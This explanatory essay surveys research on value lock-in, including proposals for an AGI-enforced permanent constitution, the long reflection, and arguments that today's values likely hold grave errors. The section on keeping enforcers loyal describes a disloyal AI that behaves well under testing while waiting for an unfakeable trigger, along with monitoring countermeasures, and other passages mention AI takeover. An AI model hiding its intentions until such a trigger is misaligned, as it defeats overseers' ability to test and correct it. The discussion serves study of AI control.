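# Value lock-in and the case for deliberating about the long-run future before acting on it

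## What is value lock-in, and what would it mean to deliberate first?

Value lock-in is an event that makes it very likely that powerful actors will only ever hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before. The idea comes from philosophers and researchers who study the very long-term future. Most of them worry about it because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. They argue that AGI might let one generation settle what civilisation pursues for as long as civilisation lasts. Some conclude that humanity should work out what is worth pursuing before anyone can lock in an answer.

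The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. It builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI whenever the text is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Periodically, it starts up an untouched original to check whether the working systems, which have continued to learn, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this check to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and question them. Nobody can build such a system today, but if somebody could, the constitution might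 outlast every nation that had a say in it.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines lock-in as the state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave a slightly weaker definition, a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman object, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), that such definitions must specify who cannot make the change. The constitution case shows the difficulty. The enforcing AGI is physically able to tear up the constitution but will not, because its makers built it not to want to, so it is unclear whether change is impossible or merely unwanted.

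Their own definition avoids the question by relying on what an imaginary observer could predict. A feature of the long-term future locks in at some moment if its outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The observer knows vastly more than anyone alive, as if she had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but she still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event by this test. So is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible.

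The authors are especially concerned about global value lock-in, in which the many different values that powerful actors might end up with narrow to a much smaller subset. Every powerful actor then holds values from that subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent. The authors would still use the term for a condition that lasts millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is, even if a meeting with an alien civilisation ends it after a billion years.

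All this assumes that the future could turn out in different ways. If Darwinian competition or moral reflection would eventually lead every civilisation to the same values, there would be little uncertainty for any event to remove. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that there are reasonable arguments for either view. They argue that AGI would make it possible to stabilise a society around many different sets of values, so early choices could decide which. They mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do so.

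They also acknowledge a drawback of the definition. A ruler who rashly fixes his first idea of a good society counts as locked in, and so does a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it will probably never change its mind, though it remains willing to, because the observer's uncertainty has fallen in both cases. For anyone who wants humanity to deliberate before committing itself, the difference between these cases matters more than anything in the definition, so a fall in uncertainty alone cannot be what they should fear.

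### Why MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence"

MacAskill thinks the definition by Finnveden and his colleagues is the best available, but he still finds "lock-in" an awkward word because it suggests that change is impossible. In some of the cases he most wants to describe, people in power shape society in a certain way and could change their minds at any time, but never do. Society can also keep changing after a lock-in event. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of highly advanced AI, the system of government might then change dramatically several times, but which country had become dominant could still matter a great deal to the long-run future.

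He therefore speaks of persistent path-dependence, and sets three conditions for it. The effect could easily not have happened if history had gone differently. It lasts, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And it predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be. The third condition rules out contingent and permanent effects that nobody would have reason to care about, such as a coin toss that settled for all time which of two equally good languages everyone spoke. MacAskill needs all three because he is answering people who think that the effects of present actions fade over long periods, with extinction as the only exception.

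On this view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. It has no precise starting point, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a reduction is "significant". MacAskill's personal estimate of how much lock-in to expect is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

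Lock-in can also happen gradually. The leaders of a new world government might at first be able to secure power for only 10 years. If they use those years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on, they can hold power indefinitely, even though they lacked the means to do so at the start. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, and thinks it can probably already be reached, given how soon he expects AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a gentler version, in which a group first makes society stable in other respects and becomes confident about its values only over hundreds of years. In both cases there is no particular day on which lock-in happens, so the advice to deliberate "before lock-in" doesn't set a clear deadline. The point of no return may also come well before the technology that makes a regime permanent.

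### Values, rulers and procedures

What is locked in depends on the world government's constitution. If it required reverence for one religion for all time, it would fix a particular value. If it required the enforcing AGI always to do what a certain group of people want, it would fix who holds power but leave their aims open. If it required civilisation to make its large decisions by democratic vote, it would fix a procedure, which voters could use to overturn any policy they had adopted.

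Locking in a ruler or regime is different from locking in values. MacAskill notes that a world dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on his values, though he thinks a dictator who never has to hear an opposing argument is less likely to reflect well. Values can also outlive every ruler who held them. The liberal ideas in the American constitution have persisted, in modified but recognisable form, for more than 250 years, through many changes of government. MacAskill cares much more about the persistence of values than about that of any individual or regime, and he treats any method the values include for revising themselves as part of those values.

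Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it plausible that an institution should be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. This may be the best kind of lock-in available, but it isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide who votes and what counts as reflection, and a permanent procedure makes those decisions permanent too.

A procedure for revising values also has to distinguish between kinds of revision. Value change is any shift over time in what people or societies value, for better or worse. Value drift is value change driven by chance, fashion or competition rather than by better reasons or evidence. Almost everyone who worries about lock-in wants value change to remain possible but would like less value drift. From inside an institution, however, the two can look alike. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that a sufficiently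 cautious institution could protect itself by forbidding all reasoning that might plausibly lead to drift, but that this would halt progress in philosophy.

### How the idea developed

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid value lock-in when choosing what task to give a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in every intellectual field. He complained that other people's proposals consisted of a few great moral principles, with no provision for the principles being wrong. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and that even this should serve only as a starting procedure, which humanity's better-informed wishes could rewrite or abolish. Within days he had demoted some of his own rules about compromise, because he thought a starting procedure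 should not already have taken irreversible steps. He conceded that different starting procedures might settle into different final ones, in which case the programmers' first choice would still shape the outcome.

The political side of the idea came from Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom thought a singleton could stop arms races and a wasteful scramble for space, but he also saw the risk of making everyone depend on one agency. Rivals can overtake or invade a badly run state, and its people can leave, but a bad singleton would have no rivals and its people would have nowhere to go. With good enough surveillance and mind control,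 he thought, it might be stable forever.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) treats lock-in as the common element in every existential catastrophe, his term for the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Losing that potential means becoming stuck with a bad set of futures, through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or civilisation surviving in a terrible form.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defines value lock-in as an event that makes a single value system, or set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, lists a world government, a dominant AGI that carries out fixed rules, and early space settlement as examples. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which takes many shapes while hot and then sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*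 (2022), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, quotes this image and calls the claims behind it contentious, including the claim that society is relatively plastic at present.

The economist Robin Hanson made a sharper complaint in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that MacAskill conflates two quite different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and long competition among many parties leaves the fittest values most common. Hanson is right that these are different, and the definition of global value lock-in covers both without distinguishing them. The remedies may even conflict, because an authority strong enough to restrain competition could itself take over.

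*Persistent Path-Dependence* is part of Better Futures, a series of six essays from 2025 on improving the futures in which humanity survives, rather than making survival more likely. By then MacAskill had set aside definitions of lock-in based on whether a state of affairs persists, such as the one in his book. Those definitions can miss a society confined to a narrow range of changing conditions, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust.

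### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal for deliberating first is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out its values before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill described it in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with the risk of extinction near zero and no attempt to settle the stars during that time. He said that a person choosing a career ought to think about it for at least a few minutes, and that tens of thousands of years are the equivalent for a civilisation that may last billions of years.

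Proposed lengths for the long reflection have varied. In one of the early statements collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill suggests a million years. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord said it could last for centuries. He pictured a public conversation that people could choose to join, about questions such as how to govern a growing number of planets and whether all humans should continue to share certain qualities.

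Every version rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may know more later. For the same reason, MacAskill, in another interview in MichaelA's collection, called it reckless to build obedient AI systems and tell them to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, at least at first.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal within a wider class. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the word viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place") for a society that has not reached a near-best future, and may not know what one would look like, but is on course to reach it. He observes that travellers lost in the wilderness can see the sense in climbing to higher ground even if they don't know where they ought to end up.

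MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two rival attitudes. Utopians work out the ideal final state of society and aim at it, but their record is poor, because each generation's perfect society has tended to horrify its descendants. Others distrust all grand designs and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill has more sympathy for this approach, but he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them. For example, society may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to invest in wisdom and security. Fixing whatever is most urgent either doesn't settle that choice or favours whichever benefit comes sooner.

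MacAskill's description of a viatopia borrows from John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean the things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for steering well, such as open options, citizens able and motivated to reflect on their values, and debate in which better arguments tend to win. He calls the list provisional, and it needs to be, because technological capability is useful for reaching almost any future but would also let a world government make its constitution permanent.

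The last item on the list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. So a society that wants to keep its options open must close some of them, starting with the option of ending the deliberation. In a passage of his 2022 book that Hanson quotes, MacAskill had already called this difficulty the lock-in paradox, meaning that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

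## How could a set of values last for millions of years?

### Why earlier attempts failed

Rulers have often tried to permanently determine what their subjects believe. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists purges from the Middle Ages to Pol Pot's rule. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 their religion had vanished from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass.

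Wiping out a rival set of values seems much easier than preserving one's own. The crusade destroyed Catharism but did not secure the Catholic Church's own position, and two centuries after the last Cathars, much of Europe was Protestant.

State Confucianism lasted much longer. The Han emperors made the Confucian classics the official learning of China in the second century BC, and the Chinese state went on testing would-be officials on them, with interruptions, until 1905. But from the fourteenth century the examiners required the commentaries of Zhu Xi, who wrote more than 1,600 years after Confucius died, so officials learned a newer doctrine from the old texts.

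Unamendable constitutional clauses have a mixed record. The United States Constitution shielded the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and a later generation abolished slavery. It also bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. That clause still stands, but only because judges, officials and soldiers choose to respect it.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine why past attempts to make values last have failed. The most obvious cause is that rulers die. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names that promised they would stand forever. After his death, the old religion returned and people demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest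 source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It is unclear how general this is, because they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Outsiders can also bring down a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because it lost a war. Foreigners can unsettle a regime without invading it, too. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. New technology also changes which values do well. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

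In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky adds that no government has ever been able to monitor everything that happens in its territory. He thinks advanced technology could remove nearly all of these causes of change. He makes an exception for competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still lose to an attacker. He says he is far from confident in this reasoning.

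### Storing a mind instead of a text

MacAskill's example of a world government that trains an AGI to enforce its constitution forever depends on an argument that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set out in detail. They assume AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but they do not assume superintelligence. They also assume that somebody is willing to invest heavily in stability, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agrees to set up the institution. They claim only that such an institution is feasible.

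The founders' first difficulty is specifying what they want in situations they cannot foresee. If they leave only a text, later readers have to guess what they would have wanted, as Zhu Xi had to with earlier texts. With AGI, the founders could also store a mind that understands the text. This might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a detailed copy of a person's brain running on a computer, or an AI designed to interpret the constitution. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, give it the facts and ask for a ruling.

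The stored mind must also stay exactly as it was. Digital error correction achieves this by storing extra information. In the simplest scheme, the institution stores three copies of every digit, compares them regularly, and resets any copy that the other two outvote. Suppose each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flipping between checks, and the errors are independent. Then two or more copies of a given digit will be wrong in about 3 out of every million checks. With five copies, the majority will be wrong in about 1 out of every 100 million checks.

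The weak point is the assumption that copies are lost independently, since one fire can destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore scatter its copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the original information. Finnveden and his colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, and they seem right, because computers already correct errors this way.

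### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Even a perfectly preserved judge has no effect if nobody obeys it, so the institution also needs AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers call this alignment, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime seeking permanence would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could stop at human-level systems. If it already dominated the world, it could ban rival AIs, so it would not matter if its own were slow and expensive. Its founders might also accept an AI that shared most of their values, since they would otherwise have to trust an endless series of human successors.

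The authors suspect that this version is solvable with enough time and effort. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world if people build powerful AI without solving it. So doubts about alignment are a reason to doubt that people could lock in the values they choose, but much less of a reason to expect politics to carry on as before.

An AI that starts out loyal to a constitution may not stay loyal. To enforce it, the AI has to keep learning about the world, and learning may change its goals if they are mixed up with its other habits of thought, as people's seem to be. The concepts used to express its goals can also shift. Suppose the constitution protects "persons" but was written by people who had never thought about digital minds. A judge who learns about digital minds must decide whether they count as persons, and it may be unclear whether the ruling applies the constitution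 or alters it.

The main safeguard is checking an AI system against its original copy. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describe a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. Some jobs need long experience, which these copies could not build up before being replaced. For these jobs, Finnveden and his colleagues propose that less experienced copies supervise the more experienced one and approve its important decisions.

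They suggest three signs that a system may have drifted. Its wishes may plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly. An original copy, after hearing a fair summary of the system's reasoning, may be confident that the system has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. Or the system's verdict may depend on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. For an important decision, the institution could start many original copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, let them discuss the case and take a majority vote. This would remove random drift but would not protect against an argument that persuades every copy. An institution that feared such arguments enough could only keep its systems away from them.

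A disloyal system might also behave well under test and wait for a signal that the testers could not fake. For example, it might act only when it saw the factors of a number so large that nobody can factorise it. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them to run the test. The authors propose supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyal plans. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for AI with readable computations could eventually have it.

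The authors are less certain about loyalty than about storage. They know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. Its judges would then meet few cases that the founders had not considered.

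But stagnation is also dangerous. A civilisation that stopped inventing things before it could leave Earth would die there, because the changing sun will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

The checks on drift also raise a moral problem. Repeatedly resetting, deceiving and interrogating a human mind would be monstrous, and doing the same to an AI might be wrong too. Finnveden and his colleagues note this problem but leave it open, partly because it would not deter unscrupulous founders.

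### Revolt, escape and aliens

In most dictatorships, the people who run the army, the power stations and the tax office can refuse to cooperate. An institution with enough loyal AGI systems could do this work without them, so strikes and desertions would not threaten it. Its opponents would have to attack it, and it would have the resources to monitor them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case in which a separate loyal AGI watches each person around the clock. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person would cost nearly $88,000 a year, several times world economic output per person. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. At the slowest of these rates, the yearly cost would fall to about $400 per person after three decades.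 This trend may not hold, because present chip designs are approaching physical limits, but the authors expect AGI to speed up research and make society much richer.

They doubt that a regime would need to go this far. It would have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor anyone, since a population that disliked the regime could not overthrow it. A regime that could stop a revolution could still let its citizens change the system by voting. The authors worry most about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

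They regard this part of the argument as solid too, with one large exception. An alien civilisation might be stronger than ours when the two first met, and surveillance at home would not help. Each side could keep its territory if territory in space is easy to defend, but if invasion is feasible, nobody can say what would happen.

The best models known to the authors, including one from 2022, suggest that humanity will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Aliens are therefore a weak objection to the claim that values could last for millions of years, though a serious one to the claim that they could last for trillions. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach, so a regime that dominated its own cluster of galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

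Setting aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a weaker claim, that there is at least a 20% chance such a society is feasible.

### Other ways to make values persist

The AGI-enforced constitution is the most complete scheme for lock-in, but several other developments would remove particular causes of change. Some could do so without a world government.

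An immortal dictator would never need a successor. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Sandberg's figure of four extra years suggests that long life alone would not help a dictator much, because most lose power in other ways. The example is frightening because the copies would also replace the colleagues who might otherwise overthrow him.

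People who chose to die could still pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children too. A dictator could create citizens who sincerely approved of him, so he would not need to monitor them.

Values could also become fixed in a free society if people designed their successors. People often say that science advances one funeral at a time, as younger scientists with better views replace older ones. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that designed its children to share its moral views would stop that progress, even if it meant well.

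People might also make their own beliefs and values permanent. With enough control over the brain, or over the code of a digital person, a believer could make herself certain of her religion for good, whatever the evidence. Someone who chose to obey a teacher, and also chose to want to keep obeying him, would have no motive to undo either choice. MacAskill worries that social pressure would spread the practice beyond fanatics, as communities came to expect their members to be permanently horrified by views the community found repugnant.

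Inventions such as farming and the printing press changed values partly because nobody could plan for them. Such upheavals would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which essentially every possible technology exists. With better forecasting, fewer leaders would also lose power through their own mistakes.

Concentrated power would remove competitors. MacAskill thinks this way of removing them is particularly bad, because the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

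Competition could stop even if power remains divided. Two countries could build their armies from AI systems that obey a treaty, after each has checked the other's systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty could remain in force even if both countries came to regret it. Many separate powers could also survive under defence dominance, where holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it.

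In notes to Forethought's collected edition of the essays, MacAskill says that star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to cross light-years in plain view, using information that was years out of date. A defender could surround the system with dust, and at close to the speed of light, hitting even a speck of dust is like a small nuclear explosion. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but if he is right, first claims to star systems could fix the balance of power permanently. He does not count this as lock-in by itself, because ideas could still spread between societies that were unable to conquer each other.

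### The arithmetic of survival

A small risk becomes a near certainty if a regime faces it for long enough. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving t years is 0.99^t, which drops to one half after about 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 7 in 10 million, roughly 14,000 times lower.

The risk from natural disasters alone might exceed that allowance. Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity's long-term potential, or 1 in a million per year. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. Biological pandemics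 would not affect machines.

The required level of risk seems easier to reach if a regime can reduce its risk gradually. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one. He takes the name from the idea in longevity research that people would live indefinitely once medicine was adding to their life expectancy faster than they aged, which could happen long before there was a cure for ageing.

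Suppose that a regime secures terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and runs a 5% risk of falling in each. Twenty such terms add up to about 10.5 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. If every term lasted only 10 years, the same 36% would have survived just 200 years. The result is quite sensitive to the risk per term:

| Risk of falling in each term | Survive 20 terms (about 10.5 million years) | Survive 40 terms (about 11 trillion years) |
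|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.01% |

A constant risk per term still means that every regime eventually falls. MacAskill gives the general condition for lasting forever in a footnote. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, and H is the sum of h(t) over the years up to T, the chance of surviving to time T is e^(−H). A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if H stays finite as T grows, which requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/t. With a 5% risk in each doubling term, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t. If the regime also halved the risk from one term to the next, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

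These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has evidence that real regimes could keep doubling their terms. The twentieth term lasts more than five million years, so a 5% risk over that term means a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. Only something like the AGI-enforced constitution could plausibly make a regime that safe. Escape velocity therefore doesn't replace the argument about AGI, because a regime that started early would still have to survive until the technology arrived.

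There is reason to think that some regimes would try to make their values last this long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that human leaders would see many wars and upheavals in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to survive and keep their positions for a normal lifetime would already need extraordinary stability. Once they had achieved it, extending it further might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that people of almost any ideology can justify staying in power. Liberal and fascist governments, for example, may each consider it reckless to risk a later takeover by the other.

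### Do the effects of present actions wash out?

Even if stable regimes are possible, many people doubt that anyone alive today can predictably affect the distant future. Civilisation has always changed, so they expect later events to eventually overwhelm the effects of present actions. They usually make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. People who make this exception conclude that the best way to help the distant future is to prevent extinction, and that trying to improve the surviving civilisation is hopeless.

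MacAskill doesn't think extinction is as exceptional as this, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. These rough figures imply about a 25% chance that the region stays empty. Someone who had no idea whether the replacements would be better or worse than us should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if no replacement were possible.

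The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover, after which a civilisation of machines would probably continue to grow. To call that outcome worse, one has to judge which of two civilisations is better in the long run. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow this judgement but forbid comparing a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a good reply to anyone who works on preventing AI takeover but believes that the effects of everything else fade over time. A more consistent sceptic could accept it and give up both judgements.

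He also denies that past change is good evidence of future change, comparing history to a roulette ball that moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Death, unruly successors and new inventions have kept societies changing, and technology may remove all three. Finnveden and his colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky points out that this puts opponents of lock-in at a disadvantage, since they have to win in every period, while a government that wants lock-in may have to win only once.

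Karnofsky's exception, competition between societies, could keep the world changing. But he suspects that endless competition would also end predictably, by filling the galaxy with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings. To keep the future open, people might need to deliberately protect it from both competition and lock-in, and that decision would itself be one of the most lasting anyone ever made.

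These replies deal well with the claim that nothing can last, but they do less to support the claim that people today can tell which lasting effects would be good. The future could settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball does, without anyone being able to steer it towards a good one. MacAskill's third condition for persistent path-dependence is that an effect must predictably change how good one expects the future to be. Stability alone does not meet this condition, which is easiest to meet in extreme cases. Most people can say with some confidence that a sadist's permanent dictatorship would be worse than a permanent democracy, but it is much harder to compare two decent constitutions.

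MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century includes both kinds of case. In a simplified example where the future can only be very good or worthless, with even odds, news that moved the odds to nearly four to one in either direction would reduce the variance by about a third. That would be a large change for one century, though most of the uncertainty would remain. The figure is MacAskill's judgement, not the result of a model or data, and a reader who doubts that AGI is coming soon, or that its goals can be kept stable, should choose a lower one.

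## Why not make today's values permanent?

Almost everyone would oppose a sadist's permanent rule, so that case says little about whether lock-in is itself a mistake. A better test is a government that means well. Suppose a democracy had the means to make a constitution permanent, and proposed to fill it with the values most of its citizens now hold, such as equality before the law, religious freedom and a ban on slavery. People who would rather deliberate first can object as follows:

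1. Today's values probably contain at least one grave error.
2. People may find and correct the error later if their values can still change.
3. Making today's values permanent would make the error permanent.
4. So nobody should make today's values permanent, unless waiting is more dangerous.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely a grave error is, how much harm it would do, and how risky it would be to wait.

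### Two reasons to expect grave errors

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. Slavery was one, and responsibility for it extended to Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

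His inductive argument is that nearly every earlier society committed grave wrongs, though many of the people involved sincerely thought they were behaving well. People today are in much the same position, so they probably have moral blind spots too. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they had no way to see how much moral progress remained, and they still crucified people and kept slaves.

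Williams accepts that errors run out eventually and that some generation has to be the first to get everything right, but he doubts that it is his. He thinks that generation's parents will probably have got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He admits that he is not a historian and that his account of the past is largely an impression.

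The argument condemns the Romans by present standards, so it seems to rely on the values it questions, but this weakens it less than one might expect. If present standards are right about the past, then nearly all societies have erred, and we can still infer that ours probably has too. If they are badly wrong about the past, that is already a serious error in today's values.

The disjunctive argument is based on the many ways a society can go wrong, rather than on history. A society can be wrong about who matters morally, what is good for them, how to share resources, how to punish, whom it must help, and what it owes to future generations, and on many of these questions it can err in opposite directions. Williams illustrates this with the question of who matters. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders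 a year for decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has even a hundredth as much of it as a person, then killing 100 million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, then about a million women a year accept a life-changing burden after an accidental pregnancy, perhaps because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should. Williams does not say which of these is true, and his argument does not depend on the answer.

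Suppose that, for each of 15 independent issues, someone is 95% confident that society is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that society is not catastrophically wrong about any of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so she should think it slightly more likely than not that society is catastrophically wrong about at least one.

The result depends on the level of confidence and on how the possible errors are related. With 99% confidence on each issue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 14%. With 95% confidence, the chance is 5% if all 15 errors would stem from a single cause, so that they occur together or not at all. It rises to 75% if the errors exclude one another, as punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently do. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and would include errors nobody has yet thought of.

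People with very different moral views agree that the world is deeply flawed, though not about why. In the essays collected by Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful killings a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and socialists see extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. These views cannot all be right, but if any one of them is, today's arrangements are unacceptable.

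Williams doubts that a society can protect itself by hedging against each possible error. Someone unsure whether eating animals is wrong can stop eating them, but a country unsure about war may be erring in either direction, by fighting too many wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress and a society that can change course quickly. He thinks governments should save for moral emergencies as they stockpile for military ones, and that laws should have sunset clauses, so that a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it.

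Williams's example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent civil war. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

This is a strong argument against permanent commitments, but not for delay in general. If a catastrophe is under way, its victims keep suffering while other people deliberate, and Williams wants society to end it as soon as possible. His argument fits best with acting now against suspected wrongs, through reforms that a later generation could reverse.

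### How much could one error cost?

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of the value civilisation could achieve lies in a narrow range of possible futures. If they are right, a grave error would probably leave the future much worse than it could be.

One way to measure a future's value is to compare it with a gamble between extinction, which counts as 0, and a best feasible future, which counts as 1. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.28 if it is exactly as good as a 28% chance of a best feasible future and a 72% chance of extinction. On this scale, a near-best future, or eutopia, is worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5.

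On this scale the claim is far from obvious. The authors describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people are free to live as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they say their intuitions strongly favour having this utopia for certain over a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, but that they have come to think those intuitions are mistaken.

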